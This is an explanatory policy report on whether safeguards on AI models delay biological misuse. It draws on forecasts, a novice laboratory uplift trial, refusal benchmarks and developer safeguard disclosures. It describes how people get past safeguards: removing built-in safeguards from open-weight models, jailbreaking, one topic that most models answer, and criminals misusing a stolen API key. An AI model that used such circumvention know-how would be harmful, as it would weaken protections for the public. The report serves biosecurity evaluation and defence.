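# Do AI model safeguards buy useful time against biological misuse, and how should they be weighed against other defences?

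## What does it mean for a safeguard to buy time?

Safeguards against biological misuse are measures that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use to try to keep their models from helping anyone make or spread a disease-causing agent. They apply mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on enormous quantities of text, much of it scientific. A model's information about viruses can help a student pass an exam or a company design a vaccine, but it might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that every member firm has published a framework committing it to safeguards against large-scale harm.

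A safeguard restricts only the model it is applied to. Once someone else offers an equally capable model without one, a person who wants to cause harm can use that model instead, so the original safeguard has only bought time. The value of that time depends on how long it lasts and what people do with it.

### Models, safeguards and the steps to an attack

Most of the best-known AI systems are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor, restrict or end that use. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, because its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are available to the public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, credits such models with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools. It also stresses that nobody can recall a model after its release and that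 users can get past the safeguards inside it, which is the drawback that matters most for biology.

Developers have several kinds of safeguard. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Abuse monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over weeks or months to find suspicious patterns that no single request would reveal. Managed access reserves sensitive capabilities for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Staged deployment starts with a small group of users and adds more as the developer confirms that the controls work.

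Filtering, unlearning and refusal training change a model's weights, so their effects are still there when someone downloads it. Classifiers, monitoring and managed access run on the developer's computers and don't apply to a downloaded copy. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open-weight models and biological risk, therefore argues that a safeguard on such a model has to be inside the weights. Even then it may not last, because whoever downloads the model can keep training it. Tamper resistance is how much retraining a built-in safeguard withstands before the blocked capability returns, and the circumvention cost is what an attacker has to spend to get that capability back.

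In outline, a person who intends a biological attack needs information, then materials, then successful laboratory work, and finally a means of release. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. AI most directly affects the information stage. Its contribution is called uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have AI, compared with having only the internet. Because every stage has to succeed, a lot of help with one stage may add little to the chance of a successful attack if another stage still stops nearly everyone.

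The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still counts laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and the firms that make synthetic DNA among the barriers to misuse, though it judges that these barriers are weakening. AI may also help with later stages of the work than it used to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software to plan experiments and automate laboratory work.

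The chain also shows where people other than AI developers can act. Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA can check each customer's order and identity, which is called synthesis screening. Health agencies can detect outbreaks sooner, and police can find plots early. These measures are better called defences than "societal safeguards", the Forum's term, because they work whatever model the attacker has.

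### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner (April 2025), makes the clearest case for treating safeguards as a way to gain time. Toner was then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, and had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. She accepts most of the case for strict control: advanced AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, enough people would attempt one, society cannot currently stop them reliably, and a single success might kill thousands or millions. But she disagrees that the only answer is to keep the models out of most people's hands permanently.

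Her reason is cost. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, because each new leader uses more computing power than the last, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it quickly gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This is the vendor's own figure, and one model doesn't establish a general trend. But the number of developers able to work at that scale had also grown. By 2024, according to a count the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

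Toner uses these two cost curves to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing, or to limit how many countries can build the largest computing clusters, has a frontier target and can concentrate on a few very expensive projects. A fixed-capability target, the kind that applies to biological misuse, concerns one level of ability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The price of reaching that level drops over time, so the number of people and machines to watch grows every year. Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop.

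She illustrates the point with uranium. Controls on nuclear weapons work tolerably well because a bomb needs a lot of highly enriched material, which few people need for anything else. If the amount and enrichment required kept shrinking, inspectors would start with a handful of enrichment plants but eventually have to inspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective at the same time, and she expects the same of any attempt to deny a fixed AI capability permanently.

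Falling costs do not by themselves give an attacker a dangerous model. Few terrorists will train their own. They are more likely to get one after another organisation releases its model's weights or has them stolen, and the chance of this grows as more organisations become able to build a model at the dangerous level. Bernardi and colleagues expect some developers to omit safeguards because they can make a product worse, and expect some countries to allow this. The delay therefore depends less on the average developer than on the least careful one able to build such a model. The argument requires only that open-weight models eventually catch up. How long they have taken in practice, known as the open-weight lag, is a separate empirical question.

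If safeguards can delay access to a fixed capability but not deny it, their value depends on how the delay is used. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. For biology, she suggests screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better outbreak detection. She warns that she is not a biosecurity expert and that her list is only a sketch. Few of these measures require the best AI model, or even any AI.

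Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited restriction, which delays the capability becoming widely available. She approves of the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is earlier forecasting, which starts the buffer sooner, so that work on defences begins before any model has fully acquired the capability. In April 2025, Toner thought a clear forecast already existed for models that help novices create known pathogens, and she cited OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of giving such help. If she was right, that buffer had been running for about eighteen months by October 2026.

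Helen Toner doubts that defenders move fast enough for a lead in AI to be sufficient protection, though she partly accepts that the best AI will always be able to defend against anything weaker. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she gives an example from computer security, where a teenager can use a newly released model for an attack long before thousands of power and water companies have updated their old software. A tool that favours defence in the long run may therefore still favour attack at first. The same is plausible for biology, where a vaccine designed in a week still has to go through trials and be manufactured.

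Toner accepts that the strategy may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even if threats arrive one at a time, the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded more dangerous, which would leave no buffer at all.

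### Lasting denial and societal adaptation

Toner was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a regime of nonproliferation, a term they borrowed from nuclear policy. As she describes it, governments would track advanced chips to stop them from spreading. Developers would secure the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused, and build safeguards to make those models less useful for attacks. The regime is meant to indefinitely keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The paper treats rivalry between great powers separately.

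The two positions share more than their titles suggest. Toner is open to each of the three measures, and many advocates of nonproliferation tell her, when pressed, that they want to delay open releases by a year or two. She differs from Hendrycks and his co-authors on the purpose of restriction. They treat it as the protection itself, which has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, while she treats it as a way to cover the time until some other protection is in place, after which it may lapse. Their case is strongest where no adequate defence can be built, since a temporary restriction would then end with nothing to replace it. She would reply that permanent denial also fails, though more slowly, and restricts liberty more.

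That drawback matters to her. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, she described a tradition that values resilience and recovery over preventing every problem, and fears that trying to prevent them all leads to authoritarian control. She favoured neither concentrating AI in a few hands nor spreading it as widely as possible, and called this the more pessimistic view because it takes both dangers seriously.

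A year before Toner, Bernardi and colleagues drew a similar distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming and building flood defences reduces the harm a given amount of warming does to people. They apply it to AI. Some measures, including safeguards, change which capabilities developers create or who gets them, while adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm.

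Their model of that harm has five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm results, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can act before each of the last three. "Avoidance" makes the dangerous use harder or costlier, "defence" lowers the chance that it succeeds, and "remedy" limits the damage if it does. Their worked examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over decisions, but the scheme also applies to biology. Synthesis screening is avoidance, because it keeps materials from the attacker. Protective equipment that stops the first infections is defence, and a vaccine that ends the outbreak is remedy.

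The scheme covers how much harm a given spread of capability would do, but not when the spread will happen or whether the defences will be ready by then. The authors do recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time, and they observe that countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner's buffer accounts for both the spread of the capability and the preparation for it, and the outcome depends on which finishes first.

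### A timeline for an imaginary capability

The window is the time between a capability's appearance in a safeguarded closed model and its availability without effective safeguards. Readiness time is how long it takes for a defence outside the AI model to be used widely enough to cut the risk. Excess risk is the amount that access to AI adds to the baseline annual probability of a human-caused epidemic. For example, if the baseline were 1% a year and the probability rose to 1.5% once anyone could use the capability freely, the excess risk would be half a percentage point a year. These figures are invented, as are the dates below, which follow one capability from forecast to defence.

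| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Tests on existing models give a clear forecast of the capability, and work on a defence begins |
| July 2027 | A closed model has the capability, behind safeguards: the window opens |
| October 2028 | An open-weight model matches it, after an open-weight lag of 15 months |
| January 2029 | Someone removes the open model's built-in safeguards: the window closes |
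| January 2030 | The defence is in wide use, after a readiness time of three years |

The window here lasts eighteen months, with fifteen from the open-weight lag and three from tamper resistance. Toner's buffer lasts two years because it begins with the forecast. The public then faces the full excess risk for one year, from January 2029 until the defence is in place. If the closed model had been released without safeguards, that exposure would have begun in July 2027 and lasted two and a half years.

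Other changes to the dates have effects of the same size. If work on the defence had begun only when the closed model appeared, rather than at the forecast, the defence would have come six months later and the exposure would have lasted eighteen months instead of twelve, the same increase as from losing six months of window. If the defence had taken two years rather than three, there would have been no period of exposure. Toner's fear about speed can be put in the same terms. If the open-weight model had followed after three months instead of fifteen, the window would have shrunk to six months and the exposure would have grown to two years.

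Real cases are more complicated than this example. Safeguards on a closed model don't stop all misuse, so some excess risk exists even during the window, and most defences become effective gradually. A defence may also stop an unskilled attacker but not a skilled one. Each dangerous capability has its own window, so a safeguard that no longer matters for an old capability may still matter for the next one.

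Whether the eighteen months prevented any harm or only delayed it depends partly on who the attackers are. If they are a few determined people who will wait as long as they must, then without a defence the delay moves their attacks from 2027 or 2028 to 2029 or later, and the epidemic still happens. If they are a changing set of people, most of whom lose the wish or the opportunity within a year or so, then each year without access prevents that year's attempts permanently. There are presumably attackers of both kinds, but nobody knows in what proportions.

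A defence that is ready in time makes the difference smaller, because the patient attacker faces it too. Toner said on The Cognitive Revolution that it helps to think of a dangerous transition period rather than a permanent state of danger. In the example, the transition ends in January 2030 because somebody built the defence. Without it, the excess risk would continue every year after the window closed, however well the safeguards had worked in 2027.

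## How much biological risk does access to AI add?

The excess risk of half a percentage point in the last example was made up. Real estimates exist, but they are all judgements, because nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help and there are few biological attacks of any kind to learn from. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history. Experiments can measure one part of the risk, uplift in the laboratory, but forecasters then have to judge how much that uplift changes the chance of an epidemic.

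### The 2025 forecasts

The largest survey of expert opinion on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute (FRI) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached various capabilities first.

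The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness non-profit, designed the test to measure how well someone can work out why a virology experiment has gone wrong. Its questions often include images, and the answers are not supposed to be online. According to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, even virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields.

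Most of FRI's respondents expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The 1.5% figure may be too high as an estimate of the current annual risk. A forecaster who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s, and is asked to imagine it passing in 2026, will probably imagine AI that is much more capable in every other way too. If AI does pass early, it may mean that progress is faster than the forecaster thought, which would be a reason to keep the 1.5%, or that the test is a poorer sign of danger than it seemed, which would be a reason to lower it. Laboratory evidence is needed to tell which is right.

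FRI also described a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two measures were in place. The first was a legal requirement for synthesis screening. The second combined safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) with a requirement that frontier models be closed.

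The two measures together removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added. Screening accounts for an unknown share of that drop, so AI safeguards don't explain all of it. The AI measure was also much stronger than anything in force today. It legally required the best models to stay closed, which would largely avoid the problem that safeguards on closed models help only until similar open-weight models are released. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply to a world in which some companies guard their closed models while others release open-weight ones some months later.

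### Novices in a laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much AI could help a novice with few safeguards in place.

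The participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Each worked individually on five tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus commonly used in research. Participants had a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked.

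Only nine people completed all three core tasks: four of those with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. That gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

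With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a further analysis, which they designed after seeing the data. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely. The AI group also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. Given more time, some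 of those people might have finished.

The tasks were easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks on the project and would probably try harder than a paid volunteer.

SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, Christopher Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended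 the wrong materials for assembling DNA. AI users first requested materials sooner than the other participants, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

### How the result changed the forecasts

Before the results were known, Active Site asked FRI to collect predictions, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group in the study would complete the three core tasks.

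| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated what a beginner can do without AI. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain. But it is a reason to be cautious about FRI's first survey, whose headline figures came from subject experts, although the superforecasters in that survey gave similar answers.

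Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and thirty did not change it. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the result surprised most of them. One likely reason is that the question covers accidents and trained attackers, and a trial with novices has little bearing on either.

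The forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of AI users completed the core tasks, against 5% of the others. It rose to 1.3% if 50% of AI users did. FRI's first survey gave a similar figure, 1.25%, for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza, though its panel and questions were different. People who study this subject seem to agree fairly well on how much risk widespread laboratory skill would bring, but less on whether AI will supply it. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

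### Why tests and laboratories disagree

AI helps novices a great deal on written tests. In the 2026 study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices who answered biology questions with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is about as high as the top of the interval from Active Site's trial. Experts using only the internet had also been scored on four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three.

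SecureBio publishes a dashboard with more than three years of results for models from nine companies, including a Bio Capabilities Index that combines many tests into one score. SecureBio reports that the best models have passed the human expert baselines and are still improving.

One explanation for the gap is that people get less out of a model than it can provide. In the study of written tests, the models on their own often did better than novices using them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a close parallel in medicine, where chatbots in one experiment identified conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but less than 35% when ordinary people described the symptoms in conversation. Experts write the questions in a test like SecureBio's and include the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter,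 or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Some of what a beginner needs is also hard to convey in words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. The transcripts also show that the models gave wrong advice. Test scores can understate the harm this does, because an error that lowers a score by one mark can make a novice lose days of work in a laboratory.

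These causes matter for late 2026 because newer models should weaken some of them faster than others. Wrong advice should become rarer as models improve. People should also find the models easier to use, because they are getting more practice and because AI agents can decide more of what to ask. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped the models diagnose what was going wrong, according to a post by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation.

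Manual skill is likely to remain an obstacle for longer, although automation may reduce the need for it. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), SecureBio's test of AI agents, a model wrote code for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly. After the model corrected errors in the code, all three attempts worked. But this was one standard procedure, and someone still had to provide the robot. Transformer reported in early 2026 that more complicated biological work had too many steps to automate fully.

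By October 2026 the models in Active Site's trial were more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that models with expert-level test scores did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025. It probably underestimates how much the models of late 2026 would help novices, but nobody has measured the gap.

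Trials of this kind are hard to run fast enough to keep up with new models. Four frontier models came out while this one was running. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of building a major biology benchmark, and says that a shortage of people able to run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four had worked on it for more than a year. The post proposes a new trial about every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting the results of the faster written tests correctly.

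The trial also did not settle how much AI helps people with training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist may need less help because they already have the manual skills, but may be better able to use it because they know what to ask and can recognise bad advice. A trial of this would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and their work is harder to score.

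### How many people would try?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it matters, because almost nobody wants to start an epidemic. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If tens of thousands of skilled people carry out so few attacks, a lack of skill may not be what has protected the public.

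Before the trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found the research on this subject "nascent, often speculative in nature". Researchers have since learned a good deal about skill but little about motive.

The usual reply is that a few attackers are enough to cause an epidemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk from attackers who act alone or in very small groups. He multiplies the number of people who could engineer a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. He estimates that about 89,000 people have the ability today. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try each year, and he uses lower rates for everyone else. He puts the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic at about one in five.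 Together, these figures give a 0.15% risk each year of an epidemic caused by such attackers.

He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also gives competent help in planning an attack. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000. He also doubles the share of people without a biology doctorate who would try, which brings the annual risk to about 1%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people AI adds belong to groups that he considers less likely to try. Given the one-in-five chance of success he assigns to an attempt, the estimates imply about one capable attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it.

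Righetti's estimate already accounts for how few people have a motive. He assumes that fewer than one person in a million would try in any year, and still gets a substantial risk because with AI that rate applies to many more people. A sceptic's best answer is that nobody can observe this rate. The historical record is too sparse to rule out a rate a tenth of his, which would make the risk a tenth as large. His 90% range for the risk with AI is 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own figures. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

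Active Site's trial is relevant to the first half of Righetti's scenario. He defines the laboratory threshold as a randomised trial in which AI enables ten more graduates in every hundred to make influenza. In Active Site's trial, in mid-2025, AI users did no better than the others at finishing the core work, even though the tasks were easier than making influenza. AI had therefore probably not crossed the threshold by then. The most important thing a new trial could establish is whether it has done so since.

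### Low, middle and high estimates

The three values below assume that people can use the AI without effective safeguards.

| | Excess risk per year | Assumption about AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04 percentage points | It raises novices' success at the core tasks from 5% to 7% | Calculated from Parry and colleagues |
| Middle | 0.5 percentage points | It enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza, and helps to plan an attack | Reviewers' medians in Righetti |
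| High | 1.2 percentage points | It matches the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test | Expert median from the Forecasting Research Institute |

The low value is derived from the estimates of Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of AI users completed the core tasks and 0.7% if 25% did. That is about 0.02 points of risk for each extra point of success. They expected 7% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat, two points above the 5%, which would add about 0.04 points of risk. The low value is right for someone who thinks that the models of late 2026 are only slightly more useful in a laboratory than those of mid-2025.

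The middle value requires AI clearly better than the models in the trial. It has some independent support, since Parry and colleagues' fivefold uplift would add 0.4 points, close to the 0.5 from Righetti's reviewers. Righetti's own estimates imply about 0.85. Because models have improved so much since the trial, the middle value seems the most reasonable one to plan with, though no experiment has yet shown that AI helps that much.

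Of the three values, the high one is the least well supported as an estimate of current risk. AI has met its condition, but the forecasters gave the figure before seeing how little an AI with a high score on that test would help novices in the lab. The risk could still be higher than this value, because all three values derive from medians, and a few forecasters who think the risk is several per cent a year would raise an average much more than a median. Anyone calculating expected deaths needs the average.

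The expected harm is still large. Righetti's reviewers put expected deaths from lone attackers at 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it, so the middle value corresponds to about 6,000 additional deaths in an average year. Nearly all of them would occur in the rare year when an attack succeeded. A safeguard that kept the capability from every attacker for one year would prevent at most those 6,000 expected deaths, and one that some attackers could get around would prevent fewer.

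## How much misuse do safeguards on closed models stop?

While only closed models have a dangerous capability, anyone who wants to use it has to go through the companies that run those models. The share of the excess risk that safeguards remove therefore depends on how many attackers those companies turn away.

Nobody has measured how much misuse safeguards on closed models stop. Researchers have instead measured how often models refuse dangerous questions, and developers have described their safeguards and a few cases where those safeguards failed. Any estimate has to combine this evidence with a judgement about how much help each kind of attacker needs.

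### How the layers work together

A request to a well-guarded closed model goes through several checks. The developer decides what the account may do, and under managed access, this depends on who the user is and why they want access. A classifier then screens the request. The model may still refuse a request that passes, because its developer trained it to refuse harmful ones. Another classifier screens the model's answer. Later, monitoring software and human investigators review the account's history, and the developer can close the account or alert the authorities.

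Layers of safeguards help most when they miss different requests. If three layers each independently missed one dangerous request in five, only one in 125 would get past all three. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to combine imperfect safeguards. In practice the failures overlap. A question that looks harmless enough to pass a classifier will often get past the model too, and one wrong setting can switch off several layers at once. If all three layers missed the same requests, together they would stop no more than one would alone.

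Novices need a lot of help. Few of those in Active Site's trial finished the core tasks, even with unguarded models. A similar novice would have to keep asking a model questions for weeks or months, and some of those questions would plainly be about a dangerous agent. Each question gives a classifier another chance to block the answer and monitoring another chance to detect the pattern.

A trained biologist already knows the routine work and may want help with only a few hard problems. Most questions about such problems come from ordinary research, so a classifier strict enough to catch the harmful ones also blocks honest scientists. Managed access is the obvious response. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access for specialised biological software, and argues that checking users also gives a basis for overseeing how they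 use it. But checking someone's identity and employer reveals little about their intentions, since a biologist with a grudge may hold a genuine university post.

An organised group has more money and patience, and it can steal access instead of applying for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations' computers. States can employ their own virologists, and advanced states can train or steal a model, so a chatbot's refusals hardly affect them. They also have less to gain from the chatbot, so they probably account for little of the excess risk.

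Anthropic's current models show how a developer can tailor its safeguards to different attackers. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. All three have classifiers meant to block CB-1 help, but only Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also restrict research useful for both good and harm. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguard. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology, is available only through trusted-access programmes and a security product.

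### How often models refuse

The most detailed public evidence on refusals comes from SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of 542 questions that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand and reviewed over three rounds. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when a member of the public asks them. Of these, 249 cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 cover dual-use research that SecureBio would let models discuss with verified scientists. The other 144 questions are harmless, though some are borderline, and a model should answer them all.

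The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They counted a response as an answer if it contained the substance of what was asked for, even with a warning. They counted a block by the developer's classifiers as a refusal, so the scores reflect those classifiers as well as the model's training.

The models refused between 5.6% (an open-weight model) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. Rates also varied within companies. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to the company concentrating its strongest safeguards on its most capable models. A low refusal rate is less concerning in a less knowledgeable model, because it can give less help.

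On 2 July the researchers repeated the test on four leading closed models, only weeks after the original runs.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Google seems to have added a filter to Gemini. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from outside the model, but by July nearly all of them did. It still answered the harmless questions about as often as before. A developer can evidently strengthen a closed model's safeguards within weeks of release, or weaken them just as fast, without changing the model's name, so an evaluation from launch day may not describe the safeguards an attacker faces three months later.

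Several AI firms helped to pay for BioTIER's development. According to Marshall and colleagues, they had no part in its questions, analysis or write-up.

### Why a refusal rate is not the share of risk removed

A model that refuses 95% of BioTIER's questions might remove much less than 95% of the excess risk, and one that refuses half might remove more than half. Refusing half could have that effect because an attack requires many answers. If a novice needs ten pieces of advice and the model independently refuses each one half the time, the chance of getting all ten is about one in a thousand, so a mediocre refusal rate would stop nearly all such novices.

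However, refusals vary by topic, so a model's average score over the 398 questions doesn't show how well it would stop a particular attacker. A single topic, which SecureBio doesn't name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question in it. A model with a 95% score would be almost as useful as an unguarded one to an attacker who needed help only with that topic, but it would still stop an attacker who also needed help with others.

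BioTIER also does not grade whether answers are correct, so a wrong answer, like those Active Site's participants often got, lowers a model's score without helping an attacker. Refusing to explain something that is in any textbook doesn't reduce risk. A developer may also have decided to answer some of the 149 dual-use questions, in which case a low score partly reflects a disagreement about policy.

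*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) shows further problems with counting refusals. Each of its 47 sets has three research questions that pose the same task and differ only in how risky the biology is. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 models by how often it refused, but its refusals best separated the risky questions from the harmless ones. Half of the 18 models in one analysis hedged on dual-use questions but then partly helped, which a yes-or-no count of refusals misses.

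BioTIER uses single questions in English and doesn't try to get around the safeguards, so it may overstate how well a model would resist a persistent attacker. Determined testers still find failures in even the best safeguards. But BioTIER may also understate the protection against misuse, because it leaves out account monitoring, bans and the fear of arrest. These probably matter most for a novice, who has to keep asking questions.

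### What outsiders have checked

In its own assessment, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of the chemical and biological findings. It recommends that major releases have, at a minimum, an assessor with access to the unpublished data, and cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example to follow.

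Such reviews deal mainly with what a model can do. The number of attackers that safeguards stop also depends on whether the safeguards are running. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, was early to raise this issue. It found decent evidence that the classifiers at OpenAI, and especially at Anthropic, were robust, but the essay said it was unclear whether every company kept its safeguards on all the time. It also said that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards and that xAI's claims were dubious.

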